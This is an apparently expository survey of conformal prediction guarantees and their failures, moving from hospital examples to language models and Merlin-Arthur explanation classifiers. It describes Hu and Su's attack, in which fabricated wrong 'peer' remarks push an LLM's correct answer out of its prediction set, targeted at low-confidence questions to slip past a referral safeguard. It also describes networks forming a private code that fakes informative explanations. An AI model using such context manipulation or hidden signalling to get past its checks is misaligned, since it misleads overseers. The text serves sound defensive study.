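If the operations are independent draws from one distribution and no scores are tied, this coverage follows a Beta distribution with parameters 90 and 10. Its mean is 90% and its standard deviation is √(0.9 × 0.1/101), or about 3 percentage points. The true coverage has a 6% chance of being below 85%. With 999 calibration operations, the standard deviation falls to 0.9 points. A hospital with only 99 calibration operations can use the 95th smallest score instead of the 90th, which gives coverage of at least 90% with 97% confidence.

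Exchangeability alone doesn't guarantee coverage for a particular calibration set. Suppose someone shuffles a fixed list of 100 operations and uses the first 99 for calibration. The 100 operations are exchangeable, and coverage is 90% on average over shuffles. But the first 99 determine which operation is left, so the coverage for any particular calibration set is either 0% or 100%.

### Ninety per cent on average and fifty for some

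The hospital uses one threshold for every operation, but some kinds are harder to predict than others. Suppose one operation in ten is an emergency. If the 25-minute margin covers 94.4% of planned operations and 50% of emergencies, average coverage is the promised 90%.

People can also create a badly covered subgroup by the way they use the sets. Suppose a program answers yes or no, and its operator acts only when the prediction set contains a single answer. Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues (2025), in *Classification with Reject Option*, point out that a set with both answers is always correct and an empty set is always wrong. If the overall error rate is α, the error rate among single answers is therefore

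(α − share of empty sets) / (share of sets with one answer).

If α = 10%, no sets are empty and half the sets contain both answers, the single-answer predictions the operator acts on are wrong 20% of the time. The paper finds that earlier work used incorrect formulas for this rate, or ignored how it varies by chance with the calibration set.

A patient would prefer a guarantee of 90% coverage for operations exactly like their own. No useful method can promise this for every possible distribution when inputs vary continuously. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, credit the result to Vovk and to Lei and Wasserman, and Angelopoulos and colleagues give a short proof:

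1. Take any distribution in which no exact input has a positive probability. Pick any input x and any answer y, however absurd.
2. Imagine a second world that produces the pair (x, y) with a tiny probability ε and otherwise follows the original distribution. In this world, the answer at x is always y.
3. The method promises 90% coverage at x in every world, so in the second world its set for x must contain y with probability at least 90%.
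4. With n examples, the data from the two worlds differ with probability at most nε. In the original world the set for x must therefore contain y with probability at least 90% − nε.
5. Since ε can be as small as one likes, that probability is at least 90%.

This holds for every answer y, so the method is no more informative than the trivial one that returns every possible answer 90% of the time. The argument resembles the one about two models that pass the same tests, except that here the data can't rule out a second distribution. It applies however well behaved the true distribution is, because the guarantee must hold for all the others too. *Conditional predictive inference with Lᵏ-coverage control* (2025) cites similar impossibility results for estimating the average or median answer at each input.

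Barber and colleagues' own theorem is about a more modest goal. Suppose the hospital wants 95% coverage in every subgroup that makes up at least 10% of operations, whatever defines the subgroup. It could run the ordinary method at 99.5%. Even if the 0.5% of operations the method missed all fell in one such subgroup, that subgroup's error rate would be at most 5%. But the ranges would be much wider. The theorem shows that, for continuous inputs, no method can do essentially better than this crude fix.

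The difficulty comes from requiring the guarantee to hold for every subgroup. If the hospital names its groups before it sees the calibration data, it can calculate a separate threshold for each, and the rank argument works within each group. But this requires more data, because each group needs at least nine calibration cases for a finite range at 90% coverage. With exactly nine, the standard deviation of the group's coverage is 9 percentage points.

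Between these extremes, the difficulty depends on how varied the groups are. Barber and colleagues show that covering every ball-shaped neighbourhood of inputs is no easier than covering every subgroup if the inputs have at least 2n + 1 dimensions, where n is the number of examples. This version of the theorem requires the guarantee to hold for all exchangeable data. If one treats the 150,528 colour values of a 224 by 224 image as continuous, the theorem still applies with about 75,000 examples.

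### Reweighting for a known shift

Uneven coverage becomes a bigger problem when the mix of cases changes. If the hospital becomes an emergency centre and emergencies rise to 80% of its operations, overall coverage falls from 90% to 59%, even though nothing has changed within either group. Separate thresholds for each group would have prevented this, because 90% coverage in each group gives 90% in any mixture of them. Coverage at every exact input would protect against any change in the inputs, but nobody can give a useful guarantee of that.

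If the hospital knows how the mix changed, it can reweight the calibration set instead. Each case's weight is the share of cases of its kind now, divided by their share at calibration. An emergency gets a weight of 0.8/0.1 = 8, and a planned operation gets 0.2/0.9 = 0.22. The threshold is the smallest score with at least 90% of the total weight at or below it. The total includes the weight of the new case, whose score is treated as infinite. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that this restores 90% coverage.

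The new assumptions are that the hospital knows the weights, that durations still depend on the inputs in the same way, and that no kind of operation is entirely new. If surgeons start using a slower technique, correct weights for the mix of patients don't help. They also don't help when a model scores the same question differently in a new context, as Hu and Su found with language models. A similar method corrects for changes in how common each answer is, but it assumes that the mix of inputs for each answer stays the same. In principle, weights can correct for any change that introduces no entirely new cases, but someone would have to know how much more or less common every combination of input and answer had become.

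Reweighting also makes the calibration set effectively smaller. If 10 of the 99 calibration operations were emergencies, those ten now carry about 80% of the weight. For a new emergency, the threshold can't be lower than the largest of their errors, so a single unusual operation can determine the range.

### A bound for a small shift

*Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022), by the same four researchers as the impossibility paper, allows an unknown shift as long as it is small. The hospital gives each calibration case a weight between 0 and 1 in advance, usually with higher weights for recent cases. As *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2023) restates the result, coverage is at least

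1 − α − Σ w̃ᵢdᵢ.

Here w̃ᵢ is the weight of case i divided by one plus the sum of the weights. The number dᵢ measures how far the data are from exchangeable. It is the total variation distance between the joint distribution of all the cases and their joint distribution after the new case and case i swap places. The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between their probabilities for the same event.

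Suppose the surgical team changed after the first 49 of the 99 calibration operations, and dᵢ is 0.2 for those 49 and zero for the 50 later ones. With equal weights, coverage can fall below 90% by at most 49 × 0.2/100, or 9.8 percentage points, so it is at least 80.2%. If the hospital gives the old operations a weight of zero, the guarantee returns to 90%, but only 50 operations are left to set the threshold.

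When the data are exchangeable, every dᵢ is zero and the guarantee stays at 90% whatever the weights. But the hospital generally can't work out the distances from its data, for much the same reason that it can't guarantee coverage at every input. Unless another source provides a limit on the shift, the hospital can use the formula to understand why coverage falls but not to calculate by how much.

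### Correcting the threshold after each error

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, remove the assumption about the data altogether. Their method keeps a working error level αₜ, which it uses in place of α, and adjusts it after every case:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ),

where errₜ is 1 if the set missed the true answer and 0 otherwise, and γ is a small step size. Each miss lowers the working level and widens the next set, and each success narrows it slightly.

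The error bound follows from adding up these adjustments over T cases. The sum gives

average error − α = (α₁ − αₜ₊₁)/(γT), with t = T.

The working level can't drift far. Once it falls below 0, the method returns every possible answer, so it can't miss and the level rises again. Once it exceeds 1, the method returns the empty set, so it must miss and the level falls. The level therefore always stays between −γ and 1 + γ, and the average error differs from α by at most

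(max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ)/(γT).

With α and α₁ at 10% and γ = 0.005, this bound is 18.1 points after 1,000 cases, 1.8 after 10,000 and 0.18 after 100,000. The first figure is so large mainly because the bound also covers having too few errors. The same equation limits the excess of errors to (α₁ + γ)/(γT), which is 2.1 points after 1,000 cases. So the hospital would miss at most 12.1% of its first 1,000 operations, even if an adversary chose them.

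A larger γ tightens the bound and makes the sets less stable. At γ = 0.05, the two-sided bound after 1,000 cases is 1.9 points. But three misses in a row at the start push the working level below zero, so the next range contains every possible duration.

This bound involves no probabilities, so it guarantees nothing about the next operation. If every tenth operation is an emergency and the range misses all of those and no others, the long-run error rate is 10%. The method also needs the true answer after every case. A hospital learns how long each operation took, but a bank never learns whether an applicant it turned down would have repaid the loan. If the true answers are available for only some cases, the bound covers only those cases.

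### Detecting that exchangeability has failed

A hospital that also keeps the actual durations can test whether the data still look exchangeable. One kind of test is easiest to understand as a bet. Suppose the hospital adds each operation to the calibration set once it knows the duration, and breaks ties between scores at random. Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues explain that, if the data are exchangeable, each prediction is then like an independent toss of a biased coin that decides whether it misses. With a 90% target, the chance of a miss is exactly 10% each time.

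A gambler who suspects that the miss rate has risen to 30% starts with £1 and stakes everything on each case. A miss multiplies the money by 0.3/0.1 = 3, and a success multiplies it by 0.7/0.9 ≈ 0.78. If misses really have a 10% chance, the expected multiplier is 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 0.78 ≈ 1, so the bet is fair. A 1939 theorem by Jean Ville implies that a series of fair bets has at most a 1% chance of ever turning £1 into £100. The hospital can therefore check after every case and raise an alarm at £100, with at most a 1% chance of ever raising a false one.

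Smaller changes take longer to detect. If the miss rate really jumps to 30%, the logarithm of the money grows by about 0.154 per case on average, so reaching £100 takes about 4.6/0.154 = 30 cases. If it rises only to 15%, even a gambler who guesses the new rate correctly needs about 380 cases.

These figures assume that the betting starts at the moment of the change. A gambler who had already bet on a 30% rate through 100 normal cases would have lost nearly all the money, and the alarm would take about 106 cases instead of 30. Splitting the £1 equally among 1,000 possible starting times reduces the loss, so the delay is about 75 cases if the change happens at any of those times.

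A small change can also go undetected because the new operations join the calibration set. As they accumulate, the threshold adapts and the miss rate returns towards 10%, possibly before the gambler has won enough. This bet can't detect a change that doesn't affect the miss rate, such as one that makes emergencies harder to predict and planned operations easier. Other bets can test for other changes. Some use only the inputs, so they can run before the true answers are known, but they can't detect a change in how the answers depend on the inputs.

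By the time the hospital gets an alarm, the guarantee has probably not applied for some time. In the example with a 30-case delay, about nine ranges have missed by then, instead of the expected three.

### From missed answers to other losses

Conformal risk control extends the method from missed answers to other kinds of loss. The loss must lie between 0 and 1, and it must never increase when the operator makes a setting, λ, stricter. For a program that marks tumours on scans, the loss could be the share of the tumour the program leaves out, and the program would mark more of the scan at a stricter setting.

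Given n calibration cases, the operator chooses the least strict λ for which

(sum of the calibration losses + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ α.

Adding 1 counts the new case as a complete failure. With 99 scans and a target of 5%, the calibration losses can total at most 4.

To see why this works, suppose the operator could also see the new case, and chose the least strict setting with an average loss of at most α over all n + 1 cases. This ideal setting doesn't depend on the order of the cases, so if they are exchangeable, the new one is equally likely to be any of them and its expected loss is at most α. In practice the operator can't see the new case and assumes the worst about it, so the actual setting is at least as strict and the expected loss can't be higher. As with coverage, the guarantee is for the average over calibration sets and new cases.

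### Certificates that hold on average

*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* uses risk control to reduce the computation needed for robustness certificates. Randomized smoothing has to run the network thousands of times for each image. The paper's method replaces most of those runs with a proxy, a quick test that adds noise to the image once and accepts the prediction if the model's confidence is above a threshold.

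To set the threshold, the developer runs the full smoothing certificate on a few hundred unlabelled calibration images. A false approval can only happen on an image that smoothing fails to certify, so the developer counts how often the proxy approves such images and raises the threshold until these approvals are rare enough. This guarantees that, on average over future images, the proxy has at most a 5% chance of approving an attacked image whose label has changed.

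An attacked image isn't exchangeable with the calibration images, so the risk-control guarantee doesn't apply to it directly. The proof applies risk control to the original image, then uses smoothing to limit how much more often the proxy can approve the attacked version. With noise of σ = 0.5 and attacks of length up to 0.14, a false-approval rate of 2.7% on clean images can rise to at most 5% under attack. The developer therefore calibrates to 2.7%. With 500 calibration images, the proxy may approve at most 12 that smoothing didn't certify.

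The results on ImageNet for attacks of this length are:

| Method | Runs of the network per image | Share of images certified | Error | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Randomized smoothing | 2,000 | 70.1% | none counted | For each image |
| Proxy alone | 51 | 56.1% | 2.3% | On average |
| Proxy, then smoothing if the proxy rejects | 829 | 72.4% | 2.3% | On average |

The proxy needs only one run, and the other 50 are for choosing the label. On its own, it certified and correctly labelled 48.5% of images, compared with 56.1% for smoothing. The reduction in runs is smaller when smoothing is used on the images that fail the proxy check. The figure of 829 runs may be slightly too low, since the paper's own formula gives about 907 if 56.1% of images pass.

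The combined method certifies more images than smoothing does, but the extra images are exactly the 2.3% counted as errors, which the proxy approved and smoothing didn't certify. Some of them may not be vulnerable, since smoothing can fail to certify a stable prediction. They make up about 4% of the proxy's approvals.

The error rate also varies by class. On CIFAR-10, for attacks of length 0.12, smoothing hadn't certified about 6% of all the images the proxy approved, but the figure was about 12% for pictures of cats and deer. A separate threshold for each class could reduce the difference, but would require a larger calibration set.

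Like smoothing, the proxy limits the size of the attack, but it also requires the clean originals to be exchangeable with the calibration images. A smoothing certificate holds for its image wherever the image came from, so an attacker gains nothing by choosing which picture to alter. The proxy's guarantee doesn't cover an attacker who alters only pictures of deer, even if every change is shorter than 0.14. It also doesn't cover an attacker who finds a single picture that the proxy tends to approve wrongly and submits it repeatedly. The paper states that the attacker must not control the distribution of the originals, and suggests using the proxy where occasional errors are tolerable, such as in auditing large datasets.

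If the original images change for reasons unrelated to an attack, the paper suggests recalibrating on a few recent inputs, which takes little effort because they need no labels. But the calibration images have to be clean, and it is hard to tell which recent inputs are clean during an attack.

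## How does conformal coverage fail in language-model systems?

The proof of conformal coverage assumes one fixed scoring rule and exchangeable cases. A language model's score for an answer depends on everything in its context, the text it receives before answering. Adding a retrieved document or another model's opinion can therefore shift the scores, even if the weights and the questions stay the same.

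### Peers who agree on a wrong answer

Hu and Su tested this with models that read one another's answers, as they do when several models debate a question. The main experiments used four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters (Qwen2.5, Llama 3.1, Mistral and Gemma 2) and multiple-choice questions from ARC-Challenge, which covers school science, and TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions.

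Each model first answered alone, and these answers set the threshold for 90% coverage. The model then saw each question again with six invented remarks from "peers", such as "I think this answer is (B)". The peers were all wrong, all right or divided. Each condition also had a version in which one peer held a title such as lab supervisor.

When all the peers were wrong, coverage fell from 90.0% to 73.9%. Adding a title made little difference (74.6%). In one run, about 20 of every 100 prediction sets lost the correct answer and 3 gained it. Coverage rose to about 94% when the peers were divided or right.

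Hu and Su illustrate the mechanism with invented numbers. In their example, the prediction set includes every answer to which the model assigns a probability of at least 0.42. When the model works alone, it assigns 0.55 to the correct answer, so the set includes it. After reading the peers' remarks, the model assigns 0.25 to the correct answer and 0.70 to the peers' answer. The set now contains only the wrong answer, even though a single-answer set normally indicates confidence.

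A model's confidence when it answers alone poorly predicts how well it resists peers that give wrong answers. Gemma and Qwen started out about equally confident, but such peers lowered the correct answer's probability by an average of 0.15 for Gemma and 0.75 for Qwen. Hu and Su suggest choosing a model only after testing how often it changes its answer under pressure. This test ranked their models fairly well, even when it used a different kind of task, but they had too few models to determine what rate would be safe.

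### The average hides the worst failures

Questions are harder to attack when the model gives the correct answer a high probability, because peers have to lower that probability a long way to push the answer out of the set. Hu and Su therefore looked at the tenth of questions where this probability was just high enough for the set to usually include the correct answer. The table shows coverage on these low-confidence questions and on all questions, with a separate threshold for each system. The combined system averages the four smaller models' probabilities.

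| System | All questions, wrong peers | Low-confidence questions, alone | Low-confidence questions, wrong peers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 60.1% | 87.0% | 36.3% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 73.0% | 87.7% | 69.0% |
| Mistral, 7 billion | 81.2% | 86.7% | 76.3% |
| Gemma 2, 9 billion | 90.1% | 86.6% | 70.6% |
| The four combined | 75.7% | 87.3% | 47.4% |
| Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 63.0% | 87.2% | 30.3% |

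Gemma's overall coverage stayed at its target while its coverage on low-confidence questions fell by 16 percentage points. Combining the models didn't cancel out their errors, because all four read the same remarks. The low-confidence figures are rough because they come from only about 30 questions. For the combined system under pressure, the standard deviation across random calibration splits was 21 points. But coverage on these questions fell for every system.

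An attacker who targets such questions can sharply lower coverage on them while barely changing overall coverage. In one test, the attacker asked the combined system each question without peers and then attacked the 10% on which it was least confident. Coverage on those questions fell from 92.2% to 51.9%, but overall coverage fell only from 90.1% to 86.0%. Using an unrelated model to pick the questions lowered coverage on them by 36 points, compared with 14 points when the attacker picked a random 10%.

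An attacker can pick the questions this way without the answer key, but still has to name a wrong answer, which the experiments supplied. An attacker who guessed at random among four options would name the correct one a quarter of the time, and naming the correct answer tends to raise coverage.

Hu and Su also tested a published safeguard that acts on an answer if it is the only one in the set, and otherwise refers the question to a person. On questions where the peers had changed the system's top answer from right to wrong, the safeguard acted on the wrong answer 12% of the time for the combined system and 71% for the largest Qwen model, which had been the most confident model before exposure to any peers.

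### Why reweighting doesn't help

Reweighting corrects for a change in the mix of inputs. In these experiments the questions are the same, so every weight is 1 and the threshold doesn't change. Even a defender who knew which questions the attacker would choose couldn't restore coverage with weights that depend only on the question.

Reweighting the calibration data fails even if the defender counts the peers' remarks as part of the input. The calibration data contain no such remarks, so computing the weights would require dividing by zero. Collecting some examples wouldn't solve the problem, because the attacker can change the remarks after the defender has estimated the weights.

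Calibrating on answers given under the same pressure restores coverage to 90.0% overall and 83.9% on the low-confidence questions. It does this by making the sets larger. For the combined system, the minimum probability for including an answer drops from 10.3% to 0.9%, and the average set grows from 2.4 to 3.1 of the four options. The safeguard then acts without asking a person on only 3.6% of questions, compared with 44.6% under the original threshold with no peers.

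To make this repair, a defender could use the looser threshold for every question without knowing which ones are under attack, since larger sets can only raise coverage on the questions nobody attacks. Hu and Su therefore overstate the difficulty when they say that the repair requires knowing which questions are under attack, and that a defender who knew could simply drop them. The defender would still have to guess in advance what kind of pressure to calibrate on, and the system would ask for help more often even when there was no attack.

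The results apply to one scoring rule, which keeps each answer whose own probability is high enough. Hu and Su also tried an alternative rule, adaptive prediction sets, and coverage did not collapse on low-confidence questions. But those sets contained nearly all four options, so coverage had little room to fall. Coverage also held at a 99% target for the same reason. All the peers' remarks were fabricated, and Hu and Su leave an attack on a deployed system to future work.

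### When the requests or the right answers change

A guarantee can also fail without an attacker. *Available Guardrails* (Priye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies classifiers that identify what a virtual assistant's user wants and answer only when a reliability score is high enough. The researchers use labelled calibration requests to choose a threshold at which at least 90% of the answers given should be right (90% precision). Their certificates come from counting errors, as in ordinary testing, rather than from conformal sets, but like conformal guarantees they depend on the calibration requests matching those in use.

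Some requests are out of scope, meaning they fit none of the classifier's intents. In the CLINC dataset, these made up 6.25% of the evaluation pool but 18.18% of the official test set, so the benchmark itself contained a shift. When Priye and colleagues raised the share to 30%, precision under the old threshold fell to 75.3%.

Reweighting can correct this because only the mix of requests has changed. With the exact weights, precision rose to 93.5%, but the system answered only 45.5% of requests. An operator would usually have to estimate the weights, and with estimated weights the system answered 68.7% of requests but its precision was 86.7%, below the target.

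Priye and colleagues also simulated a change in the correct answers. They turned some of the classifier's confident, correct answers into errors, as might happen if a company changed what a request should trigger. Because the requests stayed the same, weights based on them are all 1, as they were with Hu and Su's questions. When 5% of these answers became wrong, recalibrating on fresh labels gave a precision of 91.3%, with 51.7% of requests answered. At 10%, the method could no longer certify any threshold. This makes sense, because if a tenth of even the most confident answers are wrong, being more selective can't get precision safely above 90%.

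The developer also needs many more fresh labels as the true error rate approaches the limit. To have an 80% chance of certifying each of fifty groups of requests, the developer needs 450 answered examples per group if the true error rate is 5%, and 13,407 if it is 9%.

A monitor could alert the operator when to recalibrate, but the alert may come late. Priye and colleagues tested a monitor that obtained labels for 5% of requests. It detected a 2.5% change within 2,000 probes only 11.3% of the time.

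### Removing false claims from an answer

A multiple-choice question comes with a list of possible answers, but a request for a biography doesn't. Conformal factuality deals with this by removing doubtful claims from the model's answer:

1. A program splits each calibration answer into separate claims and scores how well supported each one seems.
2. A judge marks each claim true or false.
3. The program records the score of the highest-scoring false claim in each answer, or zero if there is none.
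4. With 99 calibration answers and a 90% target, the threshold is the 90th smallest of these recorded scores.
5. In a new answer, the program keeps only the claims that score above the threshold.

By the same argument about ranks, at least 90% of the filtered answers contain no false claim. The filter also removes true claims. Suppose an answer has two true claims, scored 0.9 and 0.5, and a false claim scored 0.7. Any threshold high enough to remove the false claim also removes the true claim scored 0.5.

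An answer with no claims left counts as a success because it contains no false ones. Rehman and Yeh (2026) show how much this matters in *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation*. They tested Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4o-mini on questions from three datasets, with each model searching for documents in several rounds before answering. Without filtering, 56% to 76% of answers contained only supported claims. With filtering at a 95% target, 95.8% to 97.2% did, so the guarantee held in all six combinations of model and dataset.

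But only 9.7% to 51.4% of the answers had any claims left. In the worst combination of model and questions, GPT-4o-mini on questions people typed into a search engine, 71.7% of the non-empty answers were fully supported. That figure seems to average the rates from 100 random splits. Pooling the splits gives about 63%, because 3.57% of all answers contained an unsupported claim and 9.7% were non-empty.

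The small calibration sets partly explain the empty answers. With 30 calibration answers, the threshold for a 95% target is the highest of the 30 scores, so one high-scoring false claim can make the filter remove every claim from most of the other answers. A larger calibration set would make the threshold less dependent on one answer, but the filter would still remove many true claims if the scores were poor at separating true claims from false ones.

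### Who decides what is true?

The factuality guarantee applies to the judge's verdicts, so it can fail when the judge is wrong. In Rehman and Yeh's experiments, the model that wrote the answers also judged the claims, using the reference answer and the retrieved documents. If a judge overlooks a false claim in 5% of the filtered answers, a 95% guarantee can mean that only 90% are free of false claims. More calibration data wouldn't reveal these errors, because the same judge would label it.

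*Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used another language model as the judge and compared its labels with human labels. It then tested what happens when the calibration answers differ from those the system gives in use. The tests covered biographies, mathematics problems and search questions.

One test used 50 examples from GPT-4 to calibrate a filter for answers from Qwen3-4B, a much smaller model. The share of answers without false claims could fall below the target, especially at high targets, and the drop was large for mathematics. Some scoring methods withstood the change but removed many more true claims, and they behaved differently with other models. An operator who upgrades the model behind a product may therefore have to calibrate again, even if the users and their questions stay the same.

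In another test, they replaced 10%, 25% or 50% of the true claims with plausible false ones. Factuality fell sharply as that share rose. Adding enough false claims to the calibration answers restored factuality to the target but left many more answers empty. If the calibration answers contained too few, the guarantee still failed. The operator would thus have to know roughly how common such claims are in use, which is much like having to know the weights for a shift.

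### When no sampled answer is right

Another approach samples several answers from the model and returns a set of them. This can't reach 90% coverage if more than 10% of questions have no correct answer among the samples. *Set-Valued Prediction for Large Language Models with Feasibility-Aware Coverage Guarantees* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) estimates this limit from the calibration data. Suppose 300 of 2,000 calibration questions have no correct answer among 20 samples. Even if the method returns all 20 every time, the lowest error rate it can guarantee under the risk-control formula is (300 + 1)/2,001, or about 15%.

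The experiments covered five models and six datasets, including medical and financial questions. Coverage usually fell short when the target was stricter than this limit, and held otherwise. More samples lowered the limit, but each extra sample helped less than the one before.

The limit also depends on what counts as correct. Li and colleagues accept an answer if a program rates it similar enough to the reference answer, and a stricter cut-off raises the limit. A lenient cut-off makes high coverage easier to reach but may accept wrong answers. Exact matching has the opposite problem, since it can reject "one half" when the reference answer is "0.5". The guarantee then holds, but the sets are larger than necessary.

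*Conformal Prediction Beyond the Seen* (Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues, 2025) makes every coverage target achievable by adding a label that means "everything else". The label covers any answer the model didn't produce, so a set that includes it can't miss the correct answer. But such a set tells the user very little, so the aim is to use the label as rarely as possible.

The method decides when to include it by estimating the chance that the correct answer is one the model hasn't yet produced. This Good–Turing estimate is the number of answers that appeared exactly once divided by the number of samples. If 3 answers appeared exactly once in 10 samples, the estimate is 30%. The estimate can be badly wrong. If the model gives the same wrong answer ten times, the estimate is zero even though the correct answer hasn't appeared. Coverage still holds on average because the threshold is set using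 calibration questions with known answers, which include mistakes of this kind.

On GSM8K, a collection of school arithmetic problems, the method reached its 95% target with the label in 16% of its prediction sets. Noorani and colleagues added the same label to two earlier methods, which needed it in 70% and 61% of sets with the same average number of samples.

### Where coverage held

Coverage held in most tests that drew the calibration and test questions from the same source. *Beyond Surface Statistics* (Wang, Kuang and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on two multiple-choice datasets at three error limits, and the average error rate was below the limit in all 30 cases. On MMLU-Pro, a collection of exam questions in many subjects, the prediction sets missed the correct answer 8.7% of the time with a limit of 10%, and 23.7% with a limit of 30%.

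These successes are weak evidence that coverage will hold in deployment. The researchers split each dataset at random, which makes the two halves exchangeable, so the results mainly confirm that the method worked as the theorem guarantees. The failures came from changes that researchers made deliberately. None of these experiments measured coverage in a live product, so they don't show how often such changes occur in practice.

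Wang and colleagues also tried a more natural change, calibrating on one school subject and testing on another. The sets missed the correct answer 14.4% of the time with an earlier method and 11.9% of the time with a score that also uses the model's internal layers, which may be less sensitive to a change of subject than the final output. The average set also shrank from 2.17 to 1.80 answers, so the improvement didn't come from returning more answers. Wang and colleagues don't claim that this restores the guarantee, since the new score still needs exchangeable data.

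## What do explanations backed by interactive proofs assume?

Conformal methods limit how often a model's answers are wrong, but they don't show what the model based an answer on. Many programs try to show this by highlighting part of the input, such as the pixels that led a network to label a photograph "boat". Most have no guarantee, and researchers have trained networks that fool them. The Merlin-Arthur classifiers of Wäldchen and colleagues guarantee that the highlighted parts carry information about the class, but the guarantee depends on the strength of an adversary and on a property of the data that nobody can yet measure on realistic datasets.

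### A private code

Suppose one network, the selector, receives a whole image and passes on a small part of it, called a feature. A second network, the classifier, predicts the image's class from the feature alone. If the classifier is nearly always right, the features look like good explanations.

A classifier can be accurate even when the features it receives are not themselves informative about the class. Suppose half the pictures show boats, half show islands, and every picture contains both sea and sky. The selector could send a patch of sea for each boat and a patch of sky for each island. The classifier would always be right, even though sea is equally common in both classes, because the selector's choice of patch indicates the class. A person who looks at the patch of sea learns nothing about why the picture shows a boat.

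Networks can develop such a code without anyone planning it. Wäldchen and colleagues trained a selector and a classifier together on pictures of five handwritten digits. The error rate stayed low even when the features were so small that they revealed little about the digit.

The *precision* of a feature is the share of inputs containing it that belong to the same class as the input it came from. The patch of sea has a precision of 50%. Measuring precision directly is hard because a feature large enough to indicate the class rarely appears twice in a dataset of photographs. Some researchers use a generative model to fill in the picture around a feature, but the model can repeat the biases of its training data. If ships in that data are always on water, the model will add water around a ship. A faulty classifier that recognises only water will then classify the picture correctly, and the ship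 will appear to be the reason.

### How Morgana breaks the code

Wäldchen and colleagues avoid modelling the data by adding an adversary. Merlin, the helpful selector, picks a feature that should lead to the right class. Morgana picks one that should lead to the wrong class. Arthur, the classifier, gets a feature without knowing who sent it, and may answer "don't know". In the example, the code breaks down as follows:

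1. Arthur has learned from Merlin that sea means "boat" and sky means "island".
2. Morgana takes a picture of a boat and sends its sky, so Arthur answers "island".
3. To avoid this mistake, Arthur learns to answer "don't know" to both sea and sky.
4. Merlin can no longer convince Arthur with sea, so he sends part of the boat, which Morgana can't find in a picture of an island.

The guarantee depends on the rules of the game. If Arthur sees Merlin's and Morgana's features side by side, he can sometimes work out which input they came from, even when neither feature indicates the class. In another design, the adversary is a second classifier that sees the part of the input the selector leaves out. Wäldchen and colleagues show that a selector could beat this adversary on film reviews by using the word "The" as a private sign that "good" means bad.

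### Two theorems

The first theorem assumes a perfect Morgana, who finds a misleading feature whenever one exists. Let ε_M be the share of inputs on which even the best possible Arthur fails, either because he doesn't name the right class from Merlin's feature or because Morgana gets him to name the wrong one. Then Merlin's features completely determine the class within some set that contains at least 1 − ε_M of the data.

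The proof starts by removing every input on which Arthur fails. Suppose Merlin picks a feature from one of the remaining boat pictures, and a remaining island picture contains the same feature. Arthur answers "boat" when he sees that feature, so Morgana could have fooled him by sending it from the island picture. But then the island picture would already have been removed, so no remaining island picture can contain the feature.

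A perfect Morgana is feasible for small tables. A census record with 14 entries has 3,432 subsets of seven, and a program can try them all. For photographs she has to be an imperfect search program, so the second theorem uses error rates measured on test data:

- The completeness error ε_c is the share of inputs for which Arthur doesn't name the right class from Merlin's feature.
- The soundness error ε_s is the share for which Morgana gets Arthur to name the wrong class.

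Each is the figure for whichever of the two classes is worse. B is the size of the larger class divided by the size of the smaller. The average precision of Merlin's features is then at least

1 − ε_c − (κε_s/α) / (1 − ε_c + κε_s/(αB)).

The assumptions concern the two remaining symbols. The *asymmetric feature correlation* κ describes how features cluster in the data. The *relative success rate* α compares Morgana's ability to find convincing features with Merlin's.

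With balanced classes (B = 1), the formula comes from the following steps:

1. Collect all the features with which Merlin convinces Arthur that a picture shows a boat. At least 1 − ε_c of boat pictures contain one.
2. If Morgana searches as well as Merlin, at most about ε_s of island pictures contain one, or she would fool Arthur more often. If she finds them only half as often, the limit doubles, which is why the formula divides by α.
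3. The collection as a whole therefore favours "boat" by odds of at least 1 − ε_c to ε_s/α.
4. Single features can be less informative than the collection. κ limits how much less, so it multiplies the second number.
5. Turning the odds into a probability gives the fraction in the formula. The separate ε_c covers the inputs on which Merlin fails.

A precision of p, if it is at least one half, gives at least 1 − H(p) bits of information about two equally common classes. Here H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p), and one bit would settle the class completely. Suppose the completeness error is 0.05 and the soundness error is 0.02:

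| κ | α | Guaranteed average precision | Guaranteed information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.93 | 0.63 bits |
| 6 | 1 | 0.84 | 0.36 bits |
| 6 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.19 bits |
| 20 | 0.5 | 0.49 | none |

The measured errors are the same in every row. Someone who knows only the test results can't tell which row applies.

Even the first row is an average, so with a precision of 0.93, up to 14% of Merlin's features could be no better than a coin toss. "Soundness" also means less here than in an ordinary interactive proof, because it is measured against only one particular Morgana.

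### Fish and fruit

Wäldchen and colleagues explain κ with an invented dataset of 14 pictures, split evenly into two classes. In the class "one fish or many fruits", six pictures each show a different fish, and the seventh shows six different fruits. In the class "one fruit or many fish", six pictures each show a different one of those fruits, and the seventh shows all six fish.

Merlin sends a fish for the first class and a fruit for the second, and Arthur answers accordingly. This strategy fails only on the two crowded pictures, which are also the only ones Morgana can exploit, so both error rates are 1/7. But each fish appears in exactly one picture of each class, so its precision is 50% and it carries no information about the class.

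The calculation of κ here uses only the pictures that contain a fish. The second class has one such picture, which contains every fish, so the fraction containing any given fish is 1. The first class has six, and only one contains that fish, so the fraction is 1/6. Dividing 1 by 1/6 gives 6. In general, κ is the largest average value of this ratio for any set of features in either class, with each input represented by its feature with the highest ratio.

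With κ = 6, the theorem guarantees an average precision of only 36%, which is true but useless. An auditor who assumed κ = 1 would calculate a minimum of 71%, well above the actual 50%. This overestimate grows with the dataset. With 100 fish and 100 fruits, both error rates fall to about 1%, and the auditor would calculate a minimum of 98% for features that are still worthless.

Nobody knows how to calculate κ for most real datasets, but it provably can't exceed the largest number of possible features in a single input. If the features are 5 by 5 patches of a 28 by 28 image, that limit is 576. To guarantee a precision of 0.93 with κ = 576, the soundness error would have to be about 1 in 29,000 instead of 1 in 50. If any subset of pixels can be a feature, the limit is 2⁷⁸⁴, or about 10²³⁶.

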